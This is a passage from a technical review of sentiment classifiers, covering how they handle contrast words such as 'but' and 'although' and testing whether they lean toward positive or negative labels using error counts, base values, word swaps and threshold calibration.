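| With both | 88.77% | 89.13% |

On sentences with "but", projection added 9.31 points and distillation added 1.92. Projection applies the rule from outside the network at each prediction, so its gain shows that the rule is useful for these sentences. The small gain from distillation indicates that the network had learned little of the rule.

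Krishna and colleagues had more success with ELMo, a pretrained language model that gives a word a different vector in each context. They fed its vectors into the same convolutional network and trained the network on whole sentences only. Accuracy rose from 78.69% to 86.51% on "A but B" sentences and from 85.98% to 88.89% on the full test set. A general improvement in classifying sentiment would not easily explain why the gap between the two shrank from 7.3 points to 2.4.

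They conclude that ELMo learns the rule without being given it. Accuracy alone could not establish this, but projection tests it more directly. Projection raised ELMo's accuracy on these sentences by only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. It also moved ELMo's predictions about half as far as it moved the original network's (0.13 against 0.27 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities). ELMo's labels for whole sentences already agreed fairly well with its labels for clause B.

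### Sentences that divide readers

Some of the remaining errors may be defensible labels for ambiguous sentences. Krishna and colleagues asked nine paid workers to rate each of 447 test sentences containing "but" or a negation as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1), and averaged the ratings. They then measured accuracy after excluding sentences whose average was close to neutral.

| Excluded averages | Sentences excluded | Original network | ELMo |
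|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.50 | 10 | 81.32% | 87.56% |
| 0.34 to 0.66 | 70 | 83.54% | 90.00% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95 | 84.54% | 91.31% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 234 | 87.55% | 93.14% |

Both networks do better on sentences that readers agree about, and ELMo's lead stays at around six points. Projection, however, lowered average accuracy on the clearest "but" sentences, those left after a cutoff above 0.85. It is therefore most useful when a sentence is ambiguous, and can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one when the rest of the sentence is clear.

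One of the ambiguous sentences is "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's erasure scores identified "revelatory" in this sentence as the most misleading word in their test. The treebank labels the sentence negative, while the rule predicts positive. The nine workers gave it an average of 0.56, which is slightly positive. Erasing "revelatory" correctly identified the word that led the network to depart from the official label, but the network's positive reading was defensible.

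The rule may also be less dependable outside film reviews. In *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning*, Gupta, Robles-Kelly and Bouadjenek (2020) trained and tested a convolutional network that received only clause B of any sentence with the form "A but B".

| "A but B" sentences from | Number | Accuracy, full sentence | Accuracy, clause B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 210 | 79.0% | 88.7% |
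| Rotten Tomatoes excerpts | 1,603 | 74.0% | 76.7% |
| Product reviews | 413 | 73.1% | 69.2% |

The loss on product reviews is within the margins of error (5.7 and 3.6 points), but there is no sign of the gain the rule should bring. A shopper who writes that a camera is excellent but the strap is short has presumably still written a favourable review. The first two rows differ even though the treebank comes from the same Rotten Tomatoes excerpts. The SST-2 network also trained on labelled phrases, which would have given it practice at judging a clause by itself.

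### Predicting from the second clause alone

Schnake and colleagues ran a similar test on a classifier without retraining it. They used the search feature of Symbolic XAI, which looks for the combination of present and absent words that best matches a classifier's interaction terms. They applied it to 36 contrast sentences and a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best match was "delightfully" (clause B) present and "Strange it is" (clause A) absent. Across the sample, words from clause B had to be present in 83.9% of the best matches, and words from clause A had to be absent in 93.5%.

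Schnake and colleagues took this as a hint that the classifier needs only clause B, and tested the idea on 410 sentences. BERT labelled 347 of them correctly (84.63%) from the full sentence and 346 (84.39%) from clause B alone. They conclude that the model ignores the first part of such sentences and bases its prediction on the second.

Clause B carries enough information for BERT to do about as well as it does with the full sentence, but this does not show that BERT ignores clause A. The classifier made 63 mistakes with the full sentence and 64 with clause B alone, and these may have been on different sentences. If none overlapped, removing A would have changed BERT's label for 127 sentences, or 31% of the total, with almost no effect on accuracy. Counting the changed labels would settle whether BERT ignores A.

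Even if no label had changed, A could still affect the output. In the worked example, removing A lowers the log-odds from −2.0 to −2.9 but leaves the label negative. A classifier can always follow the rule and still give the conceded praise some weight, as most readers would.

The search result has a similar weakness. Schnake and colleagues describe contrast sentences as ones in which B agrees with the correct label and A opposes it. Words in A tend to have terms that count against the label, so a query that excludes those words will match the terms better than one that includes them. The search would therefore favour "B without A" whether the classifier ignores A or counts it as evidence for the opposite label.

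How they chose the 410 sentences also matters. If they kept only sentences in which clause B agrees with the label, the test left out the exceptions, and B was bound to predict the label well. It would also help to know BERT's accuracy on the same sentences with "but" deleted. If it were just as high, BERT's success would owe little to "but".

### Checking the rule with word scores

A classifier can label a contrast sentence correctly for the wrong reason. Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2022), in *An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers*, give the example "the casting was not bad but the movie was awful". The label is negative, and a classifier could arrive at it by reacting to "bad" in the conceded half. They used LIME to test for this in 16 classifiers and 1,078 treebank sentences containing "but":

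1. Compute a LIME score for every word, with positive scores supporting the label "positive".
2. Multiply each positive score by the classifier's probability of "positive", and the size of each negative score by its probability of "negative".
3. Compare the results for the words before "but" with those for the words after it.
4. Pass the sentence if the prediction is correct, clause B has the larger result, and the difference is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05).

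No classifier passed on as many as 25% of the sentences. *PERCY* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2023) extended the test to 40 classifiers, added Shapley values and Integrated Gradients as alternatives to LIME, and included tweets. Every pass rate was again below 25%. More accurate classifiers were not noticeably more likely to pass (rank correlation of at most 0.15).

The test is very hard to pass because it requires statistical significance. These figures therefore don't measure reliance on clause B, and they need not contradict the near-equal accuracies that Schnake and colleagues found. Suppose that in "The acting is superb, but the plot is a mess", LIME gives "superb" +0.3, "mess" −0.5 and every other word zero. The probability of "negative" is 0.88, so "mess" counts for 0.44 and "superb" for 0.036. Clause B's total is twelve times clause A's. Yet an ordinary t-test on B's five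 words and A's four gives a p-value of about 0.4, because a single word accounts for all of B's score. The sentence fails the test even though the classifier clearly relied on B.

Another problem is that Gupta and colleagues found their sentences by searching for the word "but", which can also find sentences without a contrast. One describes a sequel that "not only fails on its own, but makes you second guess" the original. Both halves are negative, so a classifier can reasonably rely on the first. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the halves do not contrast, but they still discuss the sentence as a case in which accuracy is misleading.

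The accuracies in *PERCY* also look too high. A convolutional network with fine-tuned ELMo vectors labelled 97.5% of the treebank's contrast sentences correctly, while Krishna and colleagues got 86.5% from nearly the same design. Test sentences may have influenced the training, which would make the weak link between accuracy and pass rate hard to interpret.

LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients ranked the classifiers similarly, with rank correlations above 0.5, so the result does not depend on LIME alone. But all three methods give each word a single number, and none measures how "but" changes the effect of a clause. Removing each clause of an "A but B" sentence in turn would test reliance on B more directly and would take three runs of the classifier per sentence.

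### "Although", "despite" and the order of clauses

The clause after "but" usually matters more, so a classifier could do well on "but" sentences by favouring whatever comes last. Sentences with "although" can test for this, because "although" introduces the concession, which can come first or last. "Although the acting is superb, the plot is a mess" and "The plot is a mess, although the acting is superb" should both come out negative, but a classifier that favours the last clause would lean toward "positive" on the second.

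In *PERCY*, Gupta and colleagues require the first clause of "A though B" and "A while B" to have the larger score. But they combine the results for all the connecting words, so the pass rates do not show whether classifiers do worse when the main point comes first. Their treebank sample is the same size as the one in the earlier study of "but" alone, which suggests that the other connecting words come from the tweets.

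Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, tested "but", "yet", "although", "though", "despite" and "in spite of" with an interaction score based on grammar. Their method runs the classifier on each phrase in a sentence's parse tree and fits one weight per word to the outputs. It then measures how much the weights change when the fit includes a particular phrase. A large change means that the classifier doesn't treat the phrase as the sum of its parts. In one review, BERT's strongest interaction was where "funny" joins "but perilously slight". Every input is a grammatical phrase, so the method avoids the broken sentences that LIME creates.

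BERT responded more strongly to these words than a convolutional network and an LSTM did on the treebank and on IMDb reviews. The other two caught up on Yelp reviews, where they had 560,000 training examples, compared with 6,920 on the treebank and 25,000 on IMDb. This suggests that pretraining partly makes up for having few labelled examples of contrast. However, a strong interaction does not show which clause the classifier favours, so the classifier could still be favouring the last one.

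*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle "although" in a task other than sentiment. It gave them sentences with invented words, such as "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", and asked whether wugs are leafy vegetables. The answer is yes, because "although" signals that the preference goes against the dislike. If "because" replaced "although", the answer would be no. The invented words prevent models from relying on what they already know about vegetables.

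All 17 models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, performed at chance on connectives that mark a concession, including "but" and "although". Many did worse than chance on sentences that open with "although" or "even though", tending to give the answer that would be right for "because". Most models did better than chance with "because" and similar words. Training a model to reason step by step helped with most other connectives but not with those that mark a concession. When Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented words in the test sentences with real ones, such as "mangos" and "kale", accuracy rose, but least for concessions.

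Sentiment classification is an easier task, because it requires deciding which of two stated opinions counts for more, not inferring an unstated fact from the conflict between them. The models were also small by 2026 standards. Still, the errors on sentences that open with "although" are a reason to test sentiment classifiers with the concession in both positions, since a high score on "but" sentences could come from clause order alone.

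## Whether a classifier leans toward positive predictions

Word-removal scores can make a classifier look biased toward positive predictions. In *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) used LIME and SHAP to explain a DistilBERT classifier's predictions on IMDb film reviews. The classifier tended to label very short negative reviews as positive. To find out why, they wrote some reviews themselves, including "Would never watch again. Absolutely terrible overall. The ending was decent." The score for "decent" outweighed those for all the negative phrases combined. They concluded that one mildly positive word can make the classifier label a short review positive.

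The reported precision and recall suggest that the classifier leans toward negative predictions instead. On 25,000 positive and 25,000 negative reviews, its precision was 0.9154 (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) and its recall was 0.8586 (the share of positive reviews that it labelled positive). This implies it labelled about 3,535 positive reviews as negative and 1,984 negative reviews as positive.

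The two findings are compatible, because "positive bias" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Meaning of "positive bias" | Test |
|---|---|
| More false positives than false negatives | Count both kinds of error on labelled texts |
| A base value above zero | Run the classifier on texts with every word removed, using several placeholders |
| Positive labels for neutral text | Run the classifier on texts that people rated as neutral, and count the labels |
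| Unearned positive weight on particular words | Swap the word for a comparable one in many sentences, and compare the outputs |

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a negative text that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative is the reverse. Suppose a test set has 500 positive and 500 negative texts, and a classifier makes 45 false positives and 20 false negatives. It then predicts "positive" (500 − 20) + 45 = 525 times, although only 500 texts are positive.

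McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the surplus. It compares two labels for each text, here the true one and the predicted one, and uses only the texts on which they differ. Without a lean, each of the 65 errors would be equally likely to go either way, so

z = (45 − 20) / √(45 + 20) ≈ 3.1.

Chance alone would produce a value this far from zero about twice in a thousand tests. A cruder test, which compares the 525 positive predictions with 1,000 coin tosses, gives a z of only 1.6 and fails to detect the lean because it treats the 935 correct predictions as random too. With fewer than about 25 errors, an exact calculation based on coin tosses is safer than the formula.

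For Lungu and Trăușan-Matu's full set of reviews, the same formula gives a z of about 21 in the negative direction. The classifier could still lean toward "positive" on very short reviews, but showing this requires counts of both false positives and false negatives for those reviews. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu also write that the classifier mislabels long reviews as positive about five times as often as negative. That is hard to reconcile with the totals unless medium-length reviews produce far more false negatives than false positives.

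McNemar's test needs a roughly balanced test set. If 900 texts are positive and 100 are negative, a classifier that mislabels 5% of each makes 45 false negatives and 5 false positives. The test would indicate a strong lean toward negative predictions, although the two error rates are equal. With unbalanced data, comparing the error rates is better.

Subtracting the actual share of positive texts from a classifier's average predicted probability of "positive" shows whether it leans toward positive predictions or away from them. Accuracy cannot show this, and neither can the usual measure of calibration (how closely a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies). As *OptimismBench* (2026) points out, that measure adds up errors without their signs, so it can be the same for a model that leans one way, the other way or neither. *OptimismBench* tested 16 language models on forecasting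 events and found leans in both directions, with 14 overrating the chances of good outcomes and two underrating them.

In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) counted how often models labeled positive Amazon product reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. They used 250 positive and 250 negative reviews in each of two languages, treating one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. They compared three large language models with mDeBERTa, a multilingual network that, like BERT, reads text in both directions.

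| Model | French, false negatives | French, false positives | Japanese, false negatives | Japanese, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 20 | 19 | 19 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 2 | 11 | 8 |

In French, the three large language models leaned toward "negative" (exact McNemar test, p < 0.005 for each). mDeBERTa had no lean in French but leaned toward "positive" in Japanese (z = 2.6). The large language models' errors in Japanese tilted toward "negative", but the tilt was not statistically significant.

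These results show that sentiment classifiers do not generally favour "positive". They are weaker evidence about why particular models lean. The three large language models agreed on more than 98% of reviews, so they are not three independent confirmations. The labels come from star ratings, and a customer can give four stars but write mostly about a fault. Rajiv and colleagues found words such as "mais" (but) and "problème" in 67% to 79% of the French reviews that the models wrongly classified as negative. These percentages mean little without the same figures for the positive reviews that the models classified correctly.

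The mDeBERTa result is also weak evidence about classifiers trained on sentiment, because mDeBERTa's developers had fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Rajiv and colleagues had it choose between "The sentiment is positive" and "The sentiment is negative" by checking which followed better from the review. Nearly all of its 39 false positives in Japanese were indirect complaints, such as reviews that praised a product's design before describing how it broke. The large language models labelled more than 80% of these reviews correctly. mDeBERTa's positive lean may therefore reflect a failure to recognise polite criticism.

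### What the base value shows

A classifier with a base value of +0.4 gives a text with no words a probability of about 0.60, which is mildly positive. This need not affect any prediction. If a different placeholder lowers the base value to −0.2, the Shapley values rise by 0.6 in total and the output on the full text stays the same.

A base value above zero can also be reasonable. When all words are removed, a classifier's best prediction is the share of positive texts in its training data, which for the GLUE version of SST-2 gives log-odds of +0.23. Only the remainder, +0.17 in this example, would need another explanation.

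A text of only mask symbols is also an out-of-distribution input, so the classifier's output for it is a doubtful neutral reference. The number of symbols can affect the output as much as their type. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) measured the output for inputs of only mask symbols or only padding symbols.

| Output for an input of | 1 symbol | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols | 100 symbols |
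|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask symbols | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding symbols | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

If these outputs are log-odds, an input of one mask symbol has a 0.80 probability of being positive, and an input of 25 has a probability of 0.51. Sinha Roy and Kundu prefer the mask symbol because its output is closer to zero. That is a sensible way to choose a starting point for Integrated Gradients, but a base value chosen for being close to neutral is useless as evidence of a lean.

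The published base values for the DistilBERT classifier do not support a positive lean. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example from the library's documentation, reports base values of −0.25 and −0.16 for the opening passages of two IMDb reviews, which correspond to probabilities of 0.44 and 0.46. The two base values in SHAP's other example, −2.17 and −0.72, are also negative. But the four values vary too much for any of them to count as a property of the classifier alone.

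The worked example also shows how much the choice of placeholder matters when some words remain. The classifier gives "I like this movie." log-odds of 5.16. Replacing "like this" with two mask symbols lowers the log-odds to 0.60, while replacing it with three dots lowers them only to 4.22. "Like this" therefore seems to contribute 4.56 when masks replace it and 0.94 when dots do. Someone who saw only the version with dots might conclude that the classifier favours "positive" even without a compliment.

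One way to investigate such effects is to compare the labels for intact texts with the labels for the same texts after masking. Sridhar and colleagues use a measure of this kind, which sums, over the labels,

(share after masking) × log(share after masking / share before masking).

If a classifier labels 52.5% of intact texts and 70% of masked texts as positive, the measure is 0.064. If it labels 35% of masked texts as positive instead, the measure is 0.062. The measure therefore gives the size of the drift but not its direction, so the two shares are also needed to support a claim about positive bias. A drift that appears only after masking distorts the explanations but doesn't change how the classifier labels ordinary reviews.

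Random words are another possible reference. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, fed them to GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. On a task with the labels "neutral" and "hate", GPT-J had no preference when given random English words, but assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the task's tweets. They found no such difference on SST-2. The appropriate reference for film reviews might therefore be a random mixture of words from film reviews, averaged over many draws. Such mixtures are still ungrammatical, so error counts on real texts remain better evidence of a lean.

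### Labels for neutral text

SST-2 classifiers have no neutral label, so they label every neutral sentence incorrectly. They can show a lean by giving these sentences one label much more often than the other.

In *Why do these classification results look so polarized?*, a post on the DistilBERT classifier's discussion page, the user const7 reported four neutral sentences that the classifier labelled as negative with high confidence. It gave "Where are you going?" a 0.972 probability of being negative, and a question about the name of a software repository a probability of 0.999. In log-odds, the four range from −3.6 to −6.7. The SHAP base values closest to neutral for the same classifier were −0.16 and −0.25, so a nearly neutral base value does not guarantee nearly neutral outputs for neutral text.

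Four sentences are too few to establish a general lean toward "negative", and all four are very unlike film reviews. In a film review, a question may well be a complaint. The post does show that this classifier does not always lean positive on neutral text.

Larger samples show that the direction of the lean depends on the texts. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) gave language models 7,323 tweets from the SemEval-2017 collection and 12,748 comments from the GoEmotions collection, all of which people had marked as neutral. The models could answer "neutral", and the figures below are the percentages of texts they labelled positive or negative instead.

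| Model | Tweets, positive | Tweets, negative | GoEmotions, positive | GoEmotions, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the tweets | 14.3 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 49.2 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 54.7 | 35.5 | 25.8 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 39.6 | 39.1 | 10.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 | 33.3 | 17.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 | 21.9 | 32.8 | 42.7 |

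GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled neutral tweets as positive almost three times as often as negative, but on GoEmotions all the models leaned toward "negative". This included the fine-tuned RoBERTa, which had almost no lean on the kind of text it was trained on. Someone who had tested only the tweets could easily have concluded that language models favour "positive".

Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to associations between types of words and sentiment. In one example, ChatGPT labelled a remark about tomorrow being Monday as negative because it implied the start of a working week. In another, it labelled a satirical headline as positive because of the word "courageous". The errors correlated moderately or strongly with the frequency of words from categories such as work, money and family. But the researchers sorted texts into groups by word frequency and gave each text its group's error rate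 before computing the correlation. This averaging removes most of the variation between individual texts, so the correlations overstate how well word categories predict errors on individual texts.

A negative lean also appeared in a very different type of text, historical newspapers. *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026) tested the language model GaMS3 on 371 mentions of groups of people. Human annotators had marked 44 as negative and 40 as positive. The reported precision and recall imply that the model labelled about 94 as negative and 30 as positive.

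### Swapping a word

The score for "decent" raised a suspicion about how the classifier treats that word, but a heat-map alone cannot confirm it. If the score is a Shapley value, it depends on the other words in the review and on how the program masked them. The word is in the review's final sentence, so the classifier may simply give the ending more weight.

Controlled changes to the review can distinguish between these explanations. Moving "The ending was decent" to the start would test the effect of position, and replacing "decent" with "long" would test the effect of the compliment. A mirror image, such as "Would happily watch again. Absolutely wonderful overall. The ending was weak.", would show whether mild criticism affects a favourable review as much as mild praise affects this one. If it does, the classifier gives too much weight to mild words or to endings, and does not lean toward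 "positive".

*Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's Language Interpretability Tool, demonstrates a swap of this kind with a small SST-2 classifier and a negative review that criticises an actress's performance. A positive score means that a word supports the label "negative". Integrated Gradients gave "actress" and "her" clearly positive scores, which suggested that references to a woman made the classifier more confident that the review was negative. LIME gave both words small negative scores, which suggested the reverse.

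When "actress" was changed to "actor" and "her" to "his", the prediction stayed negative with about the same confidence, and the word scores barely changed. The classifier did not treat the two genders differently, at least in this sentence.

The swap does not show which method was wrong, because the three make different comparisons. Integrated Gradients compares "actress" with a blank vector, LIME compares versions of the sentence with and without the word, and the swap compares "actress" with "actor". Integrated Gradients and LIME can disagree about how much "actress" contributes even if "actor" contributes the same amount. Only the swap addresses the question about gender. The methods also have their own biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) measured how strongly attribution methods favour particular sentence positions on a cause-and-effect task. On one model, a form of SHAP had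 a bias of 0.11 and LIME 0.01.

Country names give the opposite result from "actress". Changing France to Afghanistan in "This film was filmed in France" lowers the DistilBERT classifier's probability of "positive" from 0.89 to 0.08, a drop of about 4.5 in log-odds. Hugging Face presents this as a bias against underrepresented populations. The drop is strong evidence that the classifier gives country names unwarranted weight, but not that it leans positive, because the same neutral sentence gets a positive label with one country and a negative label with another. Testing for an overall lean in this sentence would require averaging over many countries.

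Food names have similar effects. In Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) and the comments below it, users tried the same classifier on suggestions about what to eat. It rated the suggestion of Indian food positive with a probability of 0.863, but rated suggestions of Polish food, Cantonese food and barbecue negative, each with a probability above 0.98. "Let's go eat cats" was 0.944 positive and "Let's go eat locusts" was 0.933 negative, but adding "curried" before "locusts" made the sentence 0.694 positive. A small change of wording also reversed the rating in one commenter's test, where wanting to buy a car was negative and having bought one was positive. People picked these examples because they were striking, so they show that large swings occur but not how often.

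Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, made such swaps on a larger scale. They replaced people's names in 8,891 English tweets with common names from different countries, producing 50 versions of each tweet per country. They compared a widely used sentiment classifier's output with the language model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is. Among versions of the same tweet, less surprising names went with more positive outputs. The correlation between perplexity and positive output averaged −0.14, and it was stronger for British names (−0.18) than for Moroccan ones (−0.08).

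This supports the idea that names familiar from pretraining attract positive predictions, but the effect is small. A correlation of −0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation in the outputs. Inserting a new name reduced the number of positive predictions for every country, by 4.6% for British names and 6.5% for Spanish ones. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that their altered tweets are slightly less natural than the originals. A fair test therefore compares a name with other inserted names, not with the original text.

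Single words can also be tested in bulk. Garg, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts*, examined 400 words that a sentiment dictionary lists as neutral. They used two tests:

1. In the association test, they added "It was" and a gap to 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews, and checked after which kind of review RoBERTa considered each word more likely.
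2. In the shift test, they appended a word to each review 5, 10 or 15 times and measured how often the predicted sentiment changed. A word that lowers accuracy on negative reviews and raises it on positive ones has a positive bias.

Of the words tested, 39.25% were biased. In the association test, negatively biased words outnumbered positively biased ones by 96%, so word biases in these models mostly made positive predictions less likely. Fine-tuning more than doubled the number of biased words in the smaller RoBERTa model and more than tripled it in the larger one.

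The association test measures which words the model expects, and the other test uses out-of-distribution inputs, since its reviews end with the same word five times. Neither test therefore measures quite what a word does in an ordinary sentence. The tests largely agreed, however, sharing 70% of the negatively biased words and all of the positively biased ones. They are useful for finding possibly biased words, which can then be checked with swaps in natural sentences.

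### What moving the threshold can repair

Raising the threshold for a "positive" label from log-odds of 0 to 0.4 has the same effect on the labels as subtracting 0.4 from every text's log-odds. In the invented case with 45 false positives and 20 false negatives, suppose 15 of the false positives and 10 of the correctly labelled positive texts have log-odds between 0 and 0.4. With the new threshold, the classifier labels all 25 of these texts negative and makes 30 errors of each kind. This removes the lean but raises accuracy only from 93.5% to 94.0%.

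The developer has to choose the threshold on one set of texts and measure the result on another. A company that wants to catch every complaint may prefer a classifier that leans negative to one with equal error counts.

Shifting the threshold works best when label balance causes the lean. If 55.8% of the training texts were positive but only half of the texts in use are, subtracting 0.23 from the log-odds of a positive label corrects for the difference, provided the probabilities were accurate and the texts are otherwise similar. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3, an early large language model, also favoured whichever label was more common among the examples in its prompt, as well as labels near the end of the prompt. Changing only the order of four SST-2 examples moved accuracy between 54.3% and 93.4%. For one prompt that produced many false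 positives, raising the probability threshold from 0.50 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

Finding that threshold required labelled reviews. To avoid the need for them, Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which uses the output for an input without content, such as "N/A". In one example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 0.618 probability of being positive. The method divides the probability of each label by its probability for "N/A". In log-odds this becomes

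corrected log-odds = log-odds of the text − log-odds of "N/A",

which here means subtracting 0.48. Contextual calibration therefore treats a kind of base value as a measure of the lean and removes it from every prediction.

How well the correction works depends on its reference input. Fei and colleagues found that using "N/A" to calibrate GPT-J on sentiment tasks made the model systematically favor "positive", because "N/A" itself had a bias. Random English words avoided this problem. *LAMPO* (2024) also questions the method when one of the labels is "neutral", since an input without content should then get that label rather than equal probabilities for all labels.

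Newer models can have a preference about the answer format that looks like a sentiment bias. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) gives an example using the treebank's five grades. A model answered "5" both when 5 meant "very positive" and when it meant "very negative". Someone who tried only the first numbering could have mistaken this for a positive lean. Contextual calibration did not reduce this kind of bias, but reversing the numbering is a simple way to detect it.

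The lack of a neutral class is harder to fix. A developer can treat outputs near zero as neutral, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in their CheckList tests, but this works only if neutral texts get outputs near zero. In const7's list, the question about a repository's name has log-odds of −6.7, while "Why do you do this?", which the post lists as a negative sentence, has −5.9. A neutral band centered on zero that included the first would also include the second. Training with neutral examples is a better fix, although the RoBERTa classifier's results on GoEmotions suggest that the benefits may not carry over to other kinds of text.

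Shifting the threshold cannot correct associations with particular words, because it moves "France" and "Afghanistan" by the same amount and leaves the gap of 4.5 between them. A threshold above 0.89 would give both sentences the same label, but it would label both as negative, along with every favourable review whose probability is below 0.89. Removing the association requires changing the classifier, for example by training it on copies of the same sentence with different countries and identical labels.

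*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) uses word scores during training for a similar purpose. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier relied on user names, numbers and abbreviations in tweets, and labelled one positive tweet as negative because of them. A version trained to rely less on such tokens labelled it correctly. The method flags different tokens in different tweets, so a fixed list of forbidden words would not have the same effect.

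The Japanese reviews fall between these cases. Raising mDeBERTa's threshold for Japanese would reduce its 39 false positives, but it would also turn some correct positive predictions into errors, because the classifier would still not recognise the indirect complaints. The higher threshold would also have to apply only to Japanese, since mDeBERTa's errors in French were already balanced. The large language models that Rajiv and colleagues tested in the same study answered with a single word and no probability, so a threshold could not be applied to those answers.
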